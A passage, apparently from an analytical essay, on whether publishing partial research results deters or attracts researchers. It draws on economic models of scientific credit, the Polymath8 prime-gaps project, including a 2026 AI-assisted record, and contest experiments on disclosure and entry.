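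In one of Heesen's examples, two stages are worth 16 units of credit each and one scientist is three times as fast as the other. If both share, the faster scientist can expect 24 units and the slower one 8. Either would expect less if they alone withheld: 23.25 for the faster scientist or 5.75 for the slower one. In another example, the scientists are equally fast, but the second stage takes only a third as long as the first for the same credit. Each can expect 16 if both share, but 17 if they withhold while the other shares. Both therefore end up withholding, which still gives them 16 each but slows the project.

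Heesen's *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game* (2017), a technical companion to the article, proves that even scientists who are not especially calculating will nearly always end up sharing, provided they occasionally try a different policy and keep it when it brings more credit. The result also holds for scientists who care about credit per year, because they want to finish the project and begin another.

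Strevens (2017), in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, was more pessimistic about the priority rule. He argued that it gives competing research programmes a powerful reason not to share, but that all scientists might still be willing to sign a contract that made everyone share. As Heesen read him, scientists are in a prisoner's dilemma. They are all better off if everyone shares than if no one does, but each would do better by keeping her own results secret. A norm of sharing, enforced by disapproval, keeps them sharing.

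Strevens and Heesen disagree partly about when scientists get credit. Strevens argues that scientists pursuing the same discovery have a motive to share only after it has been made, when sharing can no longer speed it up. Heesen replied that scientists can divide most large discoveries into publishable pieces and claim credit for each. Heesen seems to be right about publishable partial results, which are the concern here, provided that the pieces earn enough credit. Strevens's account is more useful for raw data, details of method and half-formed ideas. Heesen granted that his own explanation does not cover these, and pointed to surveys in which scientists share them much less often.

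Heesen's and Strevens's models also differ on whether one scientist's gain must be another's loss. In Heesen's model, someone always finishes the project, so the total credit is fixed and a scientist who mistakenly withholds a result loses credit to her rivals. In Strevens's model, the project can fail, and sharing makes it more likely that anyone gets credit at all. Heesen conceded that Strevens's assumption is more realistic, but left open whether his own result would hold if projects could fail, which is a serious gap for problems that nobody knows how to solve.

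Heesen proposed deciding between the two accounts by looking at who complains when a scientist keeps a result secret. If Strevens is right, the scientist's direct competitors should complain, because she has broken an agreement with them. If Heesen is right, those competitors benefit from the secrecy, so the complaints should come from people on neighbouring projects who are waiting for the result.

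A contract to share everything may not be the best one available. *Openness Norms in AGI Development*, an online essay, notes that Strevens's model does not show that full sharing beats, say, a rule requiring stronger programmes to share more than weaker ones. Strevens answered that such rules would be too burdensome to run.

A sharing contract that every researcher would sign still may not bring the solution sooner. Daniela and Elton would both sign one. By the Bergstrom model's formulas, Daniela's expected gain from the whole project is 36.1 with sharing and 31.4 if only a full solution counts, while Elton's is 15.9 with sharing and 7.6 without. Elton is better off partly because he can leave. But the solution takes six weeks longer with sharing.

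### What these models leave out

Researchers cannot leave the treasure-hunt game. Banerjee and colleagues assumed that they are "committed to working on the project", arguing that professionals do most research and stick to their chosen topics. They added that the number of participants hardly matters, because the question of whether to share arises as soon as there are two. Boyer's model also has a fixed pair of scientists, who give up nothing by doing research. Heesen's scientists go straight on to the next stage, whatever the reward.

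Deterrence therefore cannot arise in any of these models, and sharing is bound to look good. The defence that Banerjee and colleagues offered doesn't help much here, because a professional can be committed to a field and still choose among its problems, as Elton does when he leaves stage two but remains a microbiologist.

The omission matters because the conditions for sharing set a minimum on the credit for early stages but no maximum. Heesen's condition explicitly allows early stages to earn more credit than their difficulty warrants. The Bergstrom example, with credit of 60 and 30 for equally difficult stages, satisfies this condition, yet Elton still leaves.

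The conflict is plainer when the credit is divided more unevenly. Suppose stage one were worth 89 and stage two 1. Researchers would have a strong incentive to publish stage one, and Heesen's theorem would guarantee that everyone shared. But no one would solve stage two, because working on it would mean giving up more outside income than the stage could return. Generous credit for early results is the surest way to get people to publish them, but it leaves too little to attract anyone to the later stage.

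### Moving credit to the later stage

The reply to Bergstrom and colleagues works only if stage one earns enough credit for Daniela to publish it and stage two offers enough for Elton to stay. Both conditions are easy to meet in their example. The following calculation uses their parameters but is not their own.

Move one unit of credit from stage one to stage two, so that the stages are worth 59 and 31. With Daniela in the race, Elton has 37.5 percent of the capital, and his expected payoff from stage two is

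0.375 × (31 − 15) − 6 = 0.

Elton exactly breaks even, so he joins, because researchers in the model join unless they expect to lose. Both researchers now work on both stages, and the expected time falls to 15/16 + 15/16 = 1.875 years. This is more than five months shorter than with withholding, and nearly seven months shorter than with sharing under the original credit. Moving a second unit of credit would avoid relying on a tie by giving Elton a small gain.

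An even split, 45 and 45, works just as well, is less delicate, and is exactly proportional to difficulty. Elton expects to gain 5.25 from stage two, and Daniela still wants to publish stage one at once. When she has just solved it, her expected payoff after subtracting her remaining costs is 57.8 if she publishes and 47.9 if she keeps it secret until one of them makes the next breakthrough.

| Credit for stages one and two | Do they publish stage one at once? | Who works on stage two | Expected time |
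|---|---|---|---|
| 89 and 1 | Yes | Nobody | Never finished |
| 60 and 30 (the original example) | Yes | Daniela | 2.44 years |
| 59 and 31 | Yes | Daniela and Elton | 1.88 years |
| 45 and 45 | Yes | Daniela and Elton | 1.88 years |
| 10 and 80 | No | Both, each after solving stage one alone | 2.31 years |

Under Banerjee and colleagues' condition, which considers only credit, Daniela publishes as long as stage two is worth no more than about 55. Both researchers therefore share and stay if it is worth between 31 and 55. Social welfare with sharing also rises, from 53.8 to 61.5, when lost work is counted year by year.

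The same remedy can bring back the strongest researcher. In the variant where Daniela has the better outside option and leaves stage two to Elton, one unit of credit for that stage is not enough to keep her. Stage two must be worth a little over 35 units before she will race Elton for it, and an even split of the credit is more than enough. The project then takes 1.88 years instead of 3.44.

Proportional credit doesn't always keep people in, though, because it ignores the entry cost. If the entry cost for stage two were 12 instead of 6, Elton would leave even with an even split. He would need stage two to be worth 47, slightly more than its difficulty alone justifies. Daniela would still publish stage one at that level, since her threshold leaves some slack. With an entry cost above about 15, no division of the 90 units would both keep Elton in and lead Daniela to publish. A stage with a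 high entry cost needs extra credit, and taking enough from the earlier stage may make people keep that stage's results secret.

Simply raising the reward for the full solution runs into the same difficulty. Kim and Poggi found that firms keep interim breakthroughs secret when the prize is very large and the law also strongly protects firms that independently discover a technology without patenting it. Disclosure would show the rival where it stands and let it change its plans, which would strengthen the rival's position in bargaining over a licence. With a moderate prize, firms patent an interim breakthrough and license it to their rival, and if the prize is too small they do no research. Scientists seldom license their results to each other, so this mechanism applies to them only loosely, but the last row of the table shows a similar effect among scientists who compete for credit alone.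 Kim and Poggi also chose assumptions under which firms never want to quit, so a prize that encourages disclosure in their model may not be enough to keep a weaker competitor in the race.

### What the remedy requires

For this to work, someone has to be able to set the credit for each stage. The models assign it a number, but in practice credit comes from the separate decisions of editors, prize committees, employers and colleagues who choose what to cite. Heesen doubted that these decisions add up to credit in proportion to difficulty. He noted that scientists tend to reward a result for its value to society, and that whoever finishes the last stage may get a large share for putting everything together. Where that happens, the last stage attracts plenty of people and the early results stay secret, which is the reverse of Elton's problem.

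The researchers themselves have no reason to make the change. Moving one unit of credit to stage two lowers Daniela's expected gain from the project from 36.1 to 30.5, and Elton's from 15.9 to 15.5. The total credit is the same, but Elton now incurs the entry cost of stage two, and Daniela no longer has that stage to herself. She would even be slightly worse off than if only the full solution counted. Strevens had in mind a contract that all the competitors would sign, but these two would lose by signing this one, so the change has to come from someone who cares about the solution, such as a funder.

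A funder can have the same effect on Elton's decision without taking credit away from anyone, by adding a prize of 1 unit for stage two and leaving stage one at 60. Daniela still publishes. In the variant where Daniela has the better outside option, the prize would have to be a little over 5. Such a prize is small relative to the time it saves, but only because the funder in the example knows exactly how much to add.

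Knowing the difficulty is the harder requirement, but the estimates don't have to be exact. Banerjee and colleagues showed that proportional credit still leads to sharing if each estimate is within a fraction ε of the truth and ε is below (1 − α)/(1 + α). (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.) In a field of ten equally able researchers, the estimates could be off by up to 82 percent. With Daniela's share of the capital, the limit is 23 percent.

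Whether the division of credit keeps Elton in the race is a separate question, and a funder who underestimates the difficulty of stage two relative to stage one could lose him. If she divided the 90 units by estimated difficulty and thought stage two was only half as hard as stage one, she would assign 60 to stage one and 30 to stage two. Elton would then drop out, because this is the same division as in the original example.

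People could easily misjudge an unsolved stage by that much. They know how hard stage one was because someone has done it, but they are still guessing how hard stage two will be when Elton decides whether to go on. For a problem like the diamond in the vault, a funder would also have to judge whether a published result had completed a stage at all.

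## The case that sharing draws researchers in

Daniela and Elton are the only people who can work on their problem, so sharing can drive one of them away but cannot bring in anyone new. In practice, a published partial result may attract researchers from other topics by making the problem fashionable, so that work on it earns more credit, or by making the next stage easier to start.

### When a researcher wants rivals

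The working paper *Scientific Disclosure and the Faces of Competition* (Jiang, Thursby and Thursby, 2012) starts from interviews with scientists. Many of them worried that if they disclosed an early result, someone with a larger laboratory would finish the project first. Researchers in molecular biology often disclose nothing until publication, while those in mathematics and computer science often post unsolved problems and invite others to work on them. The paper models each situation separately.

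In both models, a researcher has part of a solution, and her expected payoff depends on three things: the credit she is certain to get for disclosing it, the further credit she gets only if she finishes the project first, and the value of the other work she gives up.

In the molecular biology model, a researcher can tell everyone about her result or only trusted colleagues who will not compete with her. Telling everyone earns her guaranteed credit and may attract a collaborator, but it also lets others copy her work and race her to finish the project. She is less likely to tell everyone if her potential rivals are very able or if the project is novel. In this model, a novel project is worth a lot compared with the alternatives, so rivals would gladly drop their own work for it.

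Jiang and colleagues simulated about four million combinations of values for the model and found that rivals rarely entered. When the researcher told everyone, rivals entered in 1.5 percent of the combinations in which she was the ablest person in the field, and in 11.5 percent of those in which she was the least able. The latter figure rose to 20 percent when her project was very novel. These percentages depend on which values the economists chose to simulate, so they are not estimates of how often rivals enter in real life. But they do suggest that important results are the most likely to attract rivals. The researcher sees those rivals as a danger, but anyone who mainly wants the problem solved should usually welcome the extra people.

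In the mathematics and computer science model, the researcher wants rivals. She decides how much of the project to complete before disclosing it and inviting others to join. If anyone does, she gets credit for having opened the area, even if someone else finishes first. Whoever finishes first gets credit for the rest of the project, plus a bonus for each entrant, because a result in a "hot" area attracts more attention.

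This bonus can make entry self-reinforcing. Suppose the founder of the area has an ability of 1, each entrant has an ability of 0.5, and each entrant adds 80 percent of the original prize. A single entrant has a one in three chance of winning 1.8 times the original prize, for an expected reward of 0.6 times the original. With four entrants, each has only a one in six chance, but the prize is now 4.2 times the original, so the expected reward rises to 0.7 and everyone who can enter does. If each entrant added only 20 percent, the expected reward would fall from 0.4 with one entrant to 0.3 with four, and people would stop entering once they could do better elsewhere. In general, entry is self-reinforcing if the bonus per entrant, as a fraction of the original prize, is greater than an entrant's ability divided by the founder's.

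When entry does not reinforce itself, the founder of a more novel area discloses earlier and attracts more people, the opposite of novelty's effect in the molecular biology model. More researchers also enter when the founder's colleagues are more able, but she discloses later. She is less likely to finish the project before they do, so she completes more of it before disclosing and secures more of the certain credit. Jiang and colleagues described these results as preliminary, and their simulations of this model were incomplete.

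If the founder gets no credit for opening the area, and the bonus is too small to make entry self-reinforcing, she never invites anyone in. The model therefore supports the claim that sharing can draw more people to a problem, provided that colleagues remember who started it. It offers little evidence about whether the strongest people come, because all the entrants are equally able.

### A cheaper start on the next stage

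Publishing one stage can also make it easier for newcomers to start on the next. They no longer have to solve the first stage themselves, and the published solution may show them which methods are worth learning. Bergstrom and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote, but in their worked example the entry cost of stage two is 6 whether or not anyone publishes stage one.

A small reduction in the entry cost would reverse their result. Elton breaks even at an entry cost of 5.625, so he stays if Daniela's paper cuts his cost by a little over 6 percent. If the paper halved the cost to 3, a newcomer with a capital of 4 could join them and break even. Solving the whole problem would then take 1.69 years on average, compared with 2.31 years if only the full solution were publishable.

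Lowering the entry cost is a harder way to keep the strongest researcher. In the variant where Daniela has the better outside option and leaves stage two to Elton, the entry cost would have to fall from 6 to about 2.8 before she would race him for it. Most of what she gives up by entering is the value of her other work, which a published paper doesn't reduce.

### Results that leave a gap behind them

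A published result can also affect which question people work on next. In *A Quest for Knowledge*, Carnehl and Schneider (2025) represent research questions as points on a line, with similar questions close together. The further a question is from those with known answers, the more uncertain its answer. For any given chance of success, the cost of looking for the answer is proportional to this uncertainty.

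A question beyond the last known answer has an uncertainty equal to d, its distance from the nearest known answer. In a gap of length X between two known answers, the uncertainty is d(X − d)/X. A question 3 units beyond the last known answer therefore has an uncertainty of 3. If someone publishes an answer 6 units beyond the last known answer, the same question is now in the middle of a gap, and its uncertainty falls to 3 × 3/6 = 1.5. The next researcher can then have the same chance of answering it with half the effort.

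In this model, society can also use known answers to estimate the answers to nearby questions, as long as the uncertainty is below some limit, q. Researchers receive credit in proportion to the immediate value of what they find. Left to themselves, they advance by between 2q and 3q at a time and never go back, because the gaps between their results are too small to be worth filling. But if someone makes a much longer leap, which Carnehl and Schneider called a "moonshot", the next researcher works on the gap it leaves and is more likely to succeed there. They concluded that a patient funder should pay for such leaps when research is moderately costly, but not when it is very costly, because the next researcher would then probably fail even with this help.

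Gans (2025), in *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge*, objected that a direct comparison of benefits never favours such a leap. Suppose research costs nothing and someone leaps to 6q, after which a second researcher fills in the midpoint at 3q. In the model, the leap is worth about 1.15q and the midpoint adds 1.85q. Two ordinary steps of 3q would be worth 1.5q each and leave society with the same answers, so the leap only delays part of the benefit.

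Gans (2026) put this more mildly in the journal version, describing leaps as a second-best policy that makes sense only once research is costly. Carnehl and Schneider had themselves proved that leaps are not worthwhile when research is costless, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis. Gans's costless case is a poor guide to hard problems because they are costly to work on. A greater difficulty is that hard problems may be so costly that the next researcher fails anyway. The model also has only one researcher at a time, so it can explain where researchers go next but not how many are drawn in.

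### Zhang's bound and the people it attracted

The work that followed Zhang's 2013 bound on the gaps between primes is a good test of these ideas, because many of the people who took part later explained why they joined. Their accounts appear in *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), a retrospective by participants and onlookers.

Zhang remarked in his paper that the bound was not the best possible, and he left others to lower it. Within a week of the paper's release, Mark Lewko noticed that replacing one crude estimate would bring it down to 63,374,611. Tim Trudgian and then Scott Morrison made further small improvements, and other mathematicians added theirs in the comments on Morrison's blog. They soon turned the discussion into Polymath8, part of the Polymath series that Timothy Gowers had begun in 2009.

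Tao had planned to leave the problem to others and get on with his own research. But he saw that "with just ten minutes of effort" he might briefly hold the world record, and he kept coming back. The first improvements required only the first two pages of Zhang's 56-page paper. Tao then explained the rest in a series of blog posts, which made it much easier for others to join.

Several participants came from other areas. Andrew Sutherland of MIT was not an expert in this branch of number theory, but he noticed a self-contained part of the problem that suited his skill with computer searches. Gergely Harcos had just learned that funders would reject his grant proposals, and he wanted a break from his main research. The project also drew specialists. Étienne Fouvry, Emmanuel Kowalski, Philippe Michel and Paul Nelson contributed a better version of one of Zhang's hardest estimates. Michel thought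 they would probably have forgotten about this improvement without the project. Perhaps a dozen or two people were active, and many others followed along.

Polymath participants divided the work among five groups, and an improvement by one group could quickly lead to a smaller bound on gaps between primes. The Polymath wiki's *Bounded gaps between primes* logged the results day by day.

| Date | Bound | What lowered it |
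|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | 70,000,000 | Zhang's proof |
| 30 May 2013 | 59,470,640 | Small adjustments, with some help from a computer |
| 12 June 2013 | 249,180 | Polymath8's work on Zhang's method |
| End of June 2013 | Below 7,000 | The same |
| Summer 2013 | 4,680 | The same |
| October 2013 | 600 | James Maynard's new method |
| May 2014 | 246 | Polymath8 and Maynard together |

Maynard had worked on closely related problems as a graduate student. He read some of the project's posts while studying Zhang's proof, but he meant to keep his own work well away from the project to avoid competing with it. He returned to an idea from several months earlier and found a way round the obstacle that had stopped him. His method was simpler than Zhang's and did not need the most difficult part of Zhang's proof, on which Polymath8 had spent much of its effort. Tao independently reached similar conclusions.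 Maynard then joined the project for its second phase.

The hot area attracted many people but made one very strong researcher want to stay away. That did little harm here, and may even have helped, because he was trying a different approach.

Some mathematicians worried from the start that a project as prominent as Polymath8 would discourage others from working on the subject. Tao replied that other researchers had continued to publish, that two of their papers had beaten the project's record, and that new papers were appearing even faster after Maynard's result. This is good evidence against a general exodus, although it can't show how many papers there would have been without the project. Polymath8 also attracted people despite offering uncertain credit. Maynard and Pace Nielsen, who had no permanent positions at the time, both knew that hiring or tenure committees might not count their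 work on it. They took part largely because they enjoyed it and wanted to understand the new methods, motives that the models leave out.

Other Polymath projects started just as well and then stalled. One of them, Polymath7, tackled the "hot spots" conjecture for acute triangles. Roughly, this says that if someone heats a flat, insulated plate unevenly and waits, the hottest point will end up on its edge. According to Polymath, the stalled projects began with promising ideas and plenty of participants, but they ran into obstacles that nobody could get past, and too few people stayed to keep the work going. Some of Polymath7's ideas later proved useful in someone else's paper.

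All these projects were equally open, so openness alone cannot explain why Polymath8 did better. Sutherland suggested that it did better because the problem was famous, its parts were fairly independent, Tao was a very capable leader, and everyone could see progress in a single number. Without such a number, people working on a hard problem may find it much harder to tell whether they are making progress, and may leave sooner.

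### Who does the hard part

The hot-area model assumes that everyone who enters works on finishing the project, but real entrants can choose the parts that are easy or quick. Tao's account supports this worry. When Zhang's result appeared, he was working on a project he expected to take months or years. He put it aside as Polymath8 took up more of his time, and he later joined the second phase partly because it offered quick rewards for short bursts of thought. Sharing brought one of the world's strongest mathematicians to the prime gaps problem, but it took him away from another hard problem.

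Lowering the bound also did not bring a proof of the twin prime conjecture within reach. Polymath8 and Maynard relied on sieve methods, which pick out primes by ruling out multiples of smaller ones. Even with strong unproved assumptions, these methods cannot bring the bound below 6. In a comment printed at the front of Broughan's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes*, the number theorist Andrew Granville wrote that a feasible plan for proving the conjecture still needed new ideas. The journalist 梦晨 (2026) writes in *陶哲轩：假如AI早来20年，张益唐还在刷盘子* that after 2014, mathematicians came to think that further progress on the bound would need enormous amounts of computing, and that many moved on.

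Most of the people who joined Polymath8 had been working on other things, and there is no sign that they would have tried to prove the full conjecture if Zhang had not published his result. They did useful work on the easier part and then left, but that does not show that sharing deterred them from the hard part.

The events of 2026 show how quickly people can now take up the easier part. 梦晨 reported that Stadlmann had spent two years on her bound of 240 and was still working on a stronger result when she heard that OpenAI was about to publish. She then posted what she had. Song and Yue (2026) proved a bound of 236 in *Bounded Gaps Between Primes*, but the record was already 186 when they submitted the paper on 4 September.

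Unlike Axiom, OpenAI did not start from Stadlmann's paper. Su Weijie, a statistician at the company, had chosen the problem to test an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. He told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that he first used it to reach 240 on 15 August, before Stadlmann posted her result, and then reached 188 and 186. Su did not consider 186 a major breakthrough, because the basic obstacle to proving the twin prime conjecture remained. AI had made it easy enough to join the work that someone outside number theory could set a record, but the new entrants were all still working on the bound rather than on that obstacle.

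According to 梦晨, Tao responded that AI companies should try to be first with a new mathematical insight instead of first with a solution. He feared that they would use up fruitful problems for publicity without raising new questions and attracting people to study them. On this view, a partial result is valuable partly because it brings people into the field, and a race to improve a number can waste that opportunity.

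How colleagues award credit also affects what newcomers do. In an extension of his model, Gans found that researchers spend too much effort filling gaps between known results if citations generously credit contributions that overlap with other people's. They push further into unknown territory if citations mainly reward what each person alone has contributed. A fashionable alignment topic, such as using sparse autoencoders to break a language model's internal activity into interpretable features, could therefore attract many researchers while very few of them work on its hardest questions.

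## What experiments and contests show about disclosure and entry

Publishing a partial result shows rivals how far the author has got, gives them her method, and earns her credit before anyone has solved the whole problem. In the Bergstrom model, the early credit is what lets a weaker researcher leave before the hard stage. The three effects are hard to separate in ordinary science, but the organiser of a contest can change one without changing the others. Economists have run or studied many such contests, mostly among programmers and designers competing for small prizes.

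### A genomics contest with open and hidden code

*“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) reports the field experiment that Bergstrom and colleagues cited as evidence. Boudreau and Lakhani recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a platform for programming contests, and gave them two weeks to work on a problem from Harvard Medical School. Each program had to identify the gene segments that made up each of 100,000 genetic sequences, and an automated test scored it for speed and accuracy.

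Boudreau and Lakhani ranked the participants by skill, divided the ranking into consecutive sets of three, and randomly assigned one member of each set to each of three groups. In the first group, everyone's code stayed hidden until the contest ended. In the second, members could read and reuse each other's code as soon as anyone submitted it. The third group kept its code hidden for the first week and opened it for the second. Participants could see their rivals' scores even when the code was hidden, so the groups differed in access to solutions but not in knowledge of who was ahead.

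People signed up before they knew the exact problem or their group's rules, so Boudreau and Lakhani counted as entrants only those who submitted at least one program.

| | Code hidden throughout | Code hidden for one week | Code open throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
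| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

With open code, fewer people entered and those who did worked less. They reported an average of 10.0 hours, compared with 14.1 when the code was hidden, although only 60 percent answered the question. They also averaged three submissions each instead of seven. (The paper gives the average as 3.9, but 33 people made 99 submissions.) The drop in submissions probably exaggerates the drop in effort, since people with open code could learn from others' attempts and had a reason to delay showing their own.

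Yet the open group produced by far the best program. Of its 33 entrants, 30 read other people's code, viewing an average of 34 submissions each. They concentrated on approaches that were already scoring well, and their scores rose together. The top entrants got most of the benefit, and the median score was slightly lower than when code was hidden.

### How much the experiment supports the model

The difference in entry is less certain than the paper suggests. The entry rates were 18.8 percent with hidden code and 13.5 percent with open code, a difference of 13 people. A two-proportion test on these counts, which is not in the paper, gives a z of about 1.6 and a p-value of about 0.11. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 percentage point more entry with open code to 12 points less.

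Boudreau and Lakhani called the gap significant without naming a test, and said that controlling for skill made the estimate more precise. They reported standard errors of about 1 percentage point for the two entry rates, which would make the gap significant. The usual formula gives about 2.5 and 2.2 points. Matching the groups by skill justifies somewhat smaller standard errors, but they would be as small as the paper's only if skill explained more than half of the variation in who entered.

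The result for quality has a different weakness, because members of the open group copied from each other. One clever submission could raise many scores, so the group is closer to a single observation than to 33. Boudreau and Lakhani ran each condition only once because they wanted large groups. They pointed out that the results of the group with one week of hidden code mostly fell between those of the other two, as expected if openness caused the differences. This is mild reassurance, since that group's best score would fall in the middle one time in three by chance.

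The prize money was also divided differently when code was open. Each group had $1,000 a week. With hidden code, the five best programs shared all of it, including $500 for the winner. With open code, the top five shared $500, including $250 for the winner, and the other $500 went to people whose earlier code the top five said they had used. Some people may therefore have stayed out because the top prize was smaller rather than because the code was open.

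The fall in entry, even if real, differs somewhat from what the Bergstrom model describes. Elton starts and then leaves after the easy stage, whereas in the genomics contest fewer people started at all. Boudreau and Lakhani attribute this to people having less reason to work on something that others can immediately copy. The closest parallel to Elton may be the group of about 45 people who read other participants' code and never submitted any. Boudreau and Lakhani thought some of them might have given up after seeing it, but others may have been merely curious.

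The task was also unusually well suited to sharing, because programmers could improve a program a little at a time and everyone could see from an automatic score which approaches were worth copying. Boudreau and Lakhani cautioned that the better result with open code does not generalise, and suggested that hidden work does better when a problem needs a wide variety of attempts.

When a problem has no known method, trying more distinct approaches improves the chance of finding one that works. If each approach had an independent 2 percent chance of working, the 27 approaches tried with hidden code would give a 42 percent chance of success, compared with 32 percent for the 19 tried with open code. Without a reliable score, researchers who converge on one approach may be choosing it because it is popular.

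### Showing scores without showing solutions

Many contests have a public leaderboard, which shows competitors' scores but not their methods. Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied leaderboards on Kaggle, a platform where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. They used 57 large competitions, with an average of 894 teams and $30,489 in prizes, to estimate a model of when players continue or quit. They then used the model to calculate what would have happened if players had seen only their own scores. They estimated that the leaderboard increased submissions by 21 percent and the best score by 1.7 percent on average. It led stronger players to stay longer and weaker ones to quit earlier.

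Lemus and Marshall also ran an experiment with 220 students in 44 contests of five people. The students had ten days to solve a simple prediction problem for a $50 gift card, and half the contests had a leaderboard. An average of 3.5 students entered each contest with a leaderboard and 3.2 entered each contest without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions each, compared with about 8 in the others, and their best scores were higher.

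The size of this effect probably has little to do with rivalry, because students in contests without a leaderboard got no feedback and could not tell whether their attempts were any good. A fairer test of how news about rivals affects students would show all of them their own scores, with or without a leaderboard.

Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2019), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Innovation Contests*, ran such a test in a laboratory and found the opposite effect. They paired 96 students in contests of ten rounds. In each round, a student could pay $1 for a random draw that represented the quality of an innovation, and whoever had the best draw at the end won $10. Each student played eight contests in which she saw only her own best draw, and eight in which a leaderboard also showed the best draw so far by either player.

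With the leaderboard, pairs made 7.5 draws instead of 8.5, and the average quality of the winning innovation fell from 22.9 to 21.5. The student in the lead tried less because she knew she was ahead. The one behind kept trying more often, but became less willing to pay for another draw as the score to beat rose. Students could learn only how good a rival's success was, and they did not choose whether to enter.

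The two sets of results are compatible, because a leaderboard can also do harm in Lemus and Marshall's model. In their estimates, a leaderboard helps most when attempts are expensive relative to the prize and strong players' scores vary widely. Under those conditions, players who know little about their rivals tend to stop too early, and the lead changes often enough that those behind still have some hope.

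Neither setting resembles a problem that may have no solution. Hudja and colleagues describe a closer match, an experiment by Deck and Kimbrough (2017) in which an innovation either works or doesn't and nobody knows at first whether it is possible. People did better when the organiser withheld information about rivals. When people expect to hear of any success at once, hearing nothing discourages them, as it does the firms in Song and Zhao's model. But the experiment couldn't test the effect of announcing a partial result, which would be good news about the problem, because an all-or-nothing innovation has no partial results.

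### Feedback that teaches people how to improve

A published result usually contains more than a score. *Performance Feedback in Competitive Product Development* (Gross, 2017) separates what people learn about their chances from what they learn about the task. It covers 4,294 online contests in which small businesses offered about $300 for a logo. The average contest attracted 37 designers and 116 designs. The businesses could rate designs from one to five stars while the contest was open. Designers saw their own ratings, their rivals' designs, and how many designs had each rating, but not which rival had which rating.

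A contest sponsor who rated every design attracted about 14 fewer designers than one who rated none, after allowing for differences such as the size of the prize. This is a correlation, since sponsors chose how much feedback to give. Within contests, about 70 percent of designers whose first rating was one star submitted nothing more, compared with 39 percent of those who started with four or five stars. Designers were also more likely to quit if a rival already had a high rating, and this could lead even highly rated designers to quit.

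Among designers who stayed in the contest and whose first design earned one star, 51 percent improved on their second attempt if they had already seen the rating, compared with 26 percent if they hadn't.

Gross compared these effects by simulating contests among three designers. Rating every design reduced the number of submissions by 10 percent but multiplied the number of five-star designs by about 5.5. Almost all of this gain came from learning. When ratings affected only designers' decisions to continue, the number of five-star designs rose by 15 percent. When designers could learn from their ratings but could not use them to judge their chances, the number rose about ninefold.

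A contest organiser can keep most of the benefit of feedback by giving each participant their ratings privately. In Gross's simulations, private feedback led to more submissions and slightly more five-star designs than public feedback. A published paper that explains a useful method, however, also reveals that its author is ahead. Still, these figures suggest that publishing a result with a method others can use may be worth a considerable loss of participants, at least when people can tell whether their next attempt is better.

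### How the strongest respond to rivals

The average response to more rivals can hide a difference between strong and weak competitors. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 755 TopCoder contests from 2005 to 2007. The platform randomly assigned 2,775 programmers to contests with different numbers of rivals. Most programmers performed worse when they had more rivals, but the most skilled performed better.

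The explanation is that programmers differ in how much they have to lose when another rival enters. A weak programmer has almost no chance of a prize, so another rival makes little difference. A middling programmer is already in a close race, and another rival reduces her chances enough that she eases off. A very strong programmer expects to win comfortably. The newcomer is probably middling, and the strong programmer gains by working a little harder to stay ahead of more rivals.

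*When Rivalry Backfires* (2025) found a similar divide among 16,846 programmers. When chance put programmers in a contest against people with whom they had a history of rivalry, their performance improved on average, but the more skilled benefited more and the less skilled did worse.

If sharing brings in many ordinary newcomers, the strongest researchers may therefore work harder, but they may respond differently to an equal. The highly rated designers in Gross's study sometimes quit when they learned of highly rated rivals, and Boudreau and colleagues cite earlier research in which people performed worse against a much stronger opponent. Who published the last result may matter more to a leading researcher than how many people read it.

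These studies are a weak test of whether the strongest researchers stay out, because they mostly observe people who have already joined. Boudreau and Lakhani looked for differences in skill between the groups in the genomics contest and found none, but it is unclear from their footnote whether they compared the entrants or everyone assigned to each group. With only 46 entrants in one group and 33 in the other, they could have missed a substantial difference anyway.

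In the variant of the Bergstrom model where Daniela leaves, the result depends on how good the strongest people's alternatives are. Gross's data give a hint about this. Gross estimated what each designer gave up to make a design, assuming that people continue until another design would cost them more than it is likely to win. The average was $3.86. The estimate rose with a designer's ratings and record of wins, which Gross took as a sign that better designers have better alternatives. But Daniela leaves only if her alternatives improve by more than her ability does. Gross did not test this, and logo designs with an estimated cost of about $4 each are a poor guide to the offers a leading scientist receives.

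### What the losers of a race receive

Most of these contests paid only the winner or the top few, much as in the Bergstrom model. Rewards in science are split more evenly, at least in the structural biology races that Hill and Stein studied, where the losing papers received 44 percent of each pair's total citations. The biologists they surveyed expected a penalty nearly three times as large as the real one, but they still expected the losing paper to receive 29 percent.

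The following table shows what Daniela and Elton would each expect to gain if both raced in stage two of the example, under different divisions of credit. The reward is 30 and the entry cost is 6. Neither Hill and Stein nor Bergstrom and colleagues made this calculation.

| How the two share the credit for stage two | Daniela's expected gain | Elton's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| The loser gets nothing (the original example) | 3.4 | −0.4 |
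| The loser gets 29 percent (what biologists expect) | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| The loser gets 44 percent (what Hill and Stein measured) | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| The loser gets half | −0.4 | 3.4 |
| The division depends on reputation as well | 2.9 | 0.1 |

Elton stays in every case except the original one. The evidence from structural biology therefore undermines the example.

But generous credit for losers also makes winning less valuable, which matters most to the person likely to win. If the loser's share exceeds 45 percent, Daniela no longer gains and would leave the stage to Elton. The measured average is 44 percent, just below that threshold. So a field that treats the first and second papers almost equally may lose its strongest researchers while keeping weaker ones.

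The last row of the table uses Hill and Stein's figures for races between a well-known laboratory and a little-known one. The well-known laboratory received 65 percent of the citations if it won and 54 percent if it lost. If Daniela is the well-known competitor, she has a strong reason to stay, while Elton barely breaks even. Her reputation restores some of the advantage she loses when second place also earns credit.

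These figures probably overstate what Elton could expect, since the losing biologists had finished their work, while he may have nothing to submit when Daniela publishes. But he would break even if he could expect to get about a ninth of what they received.

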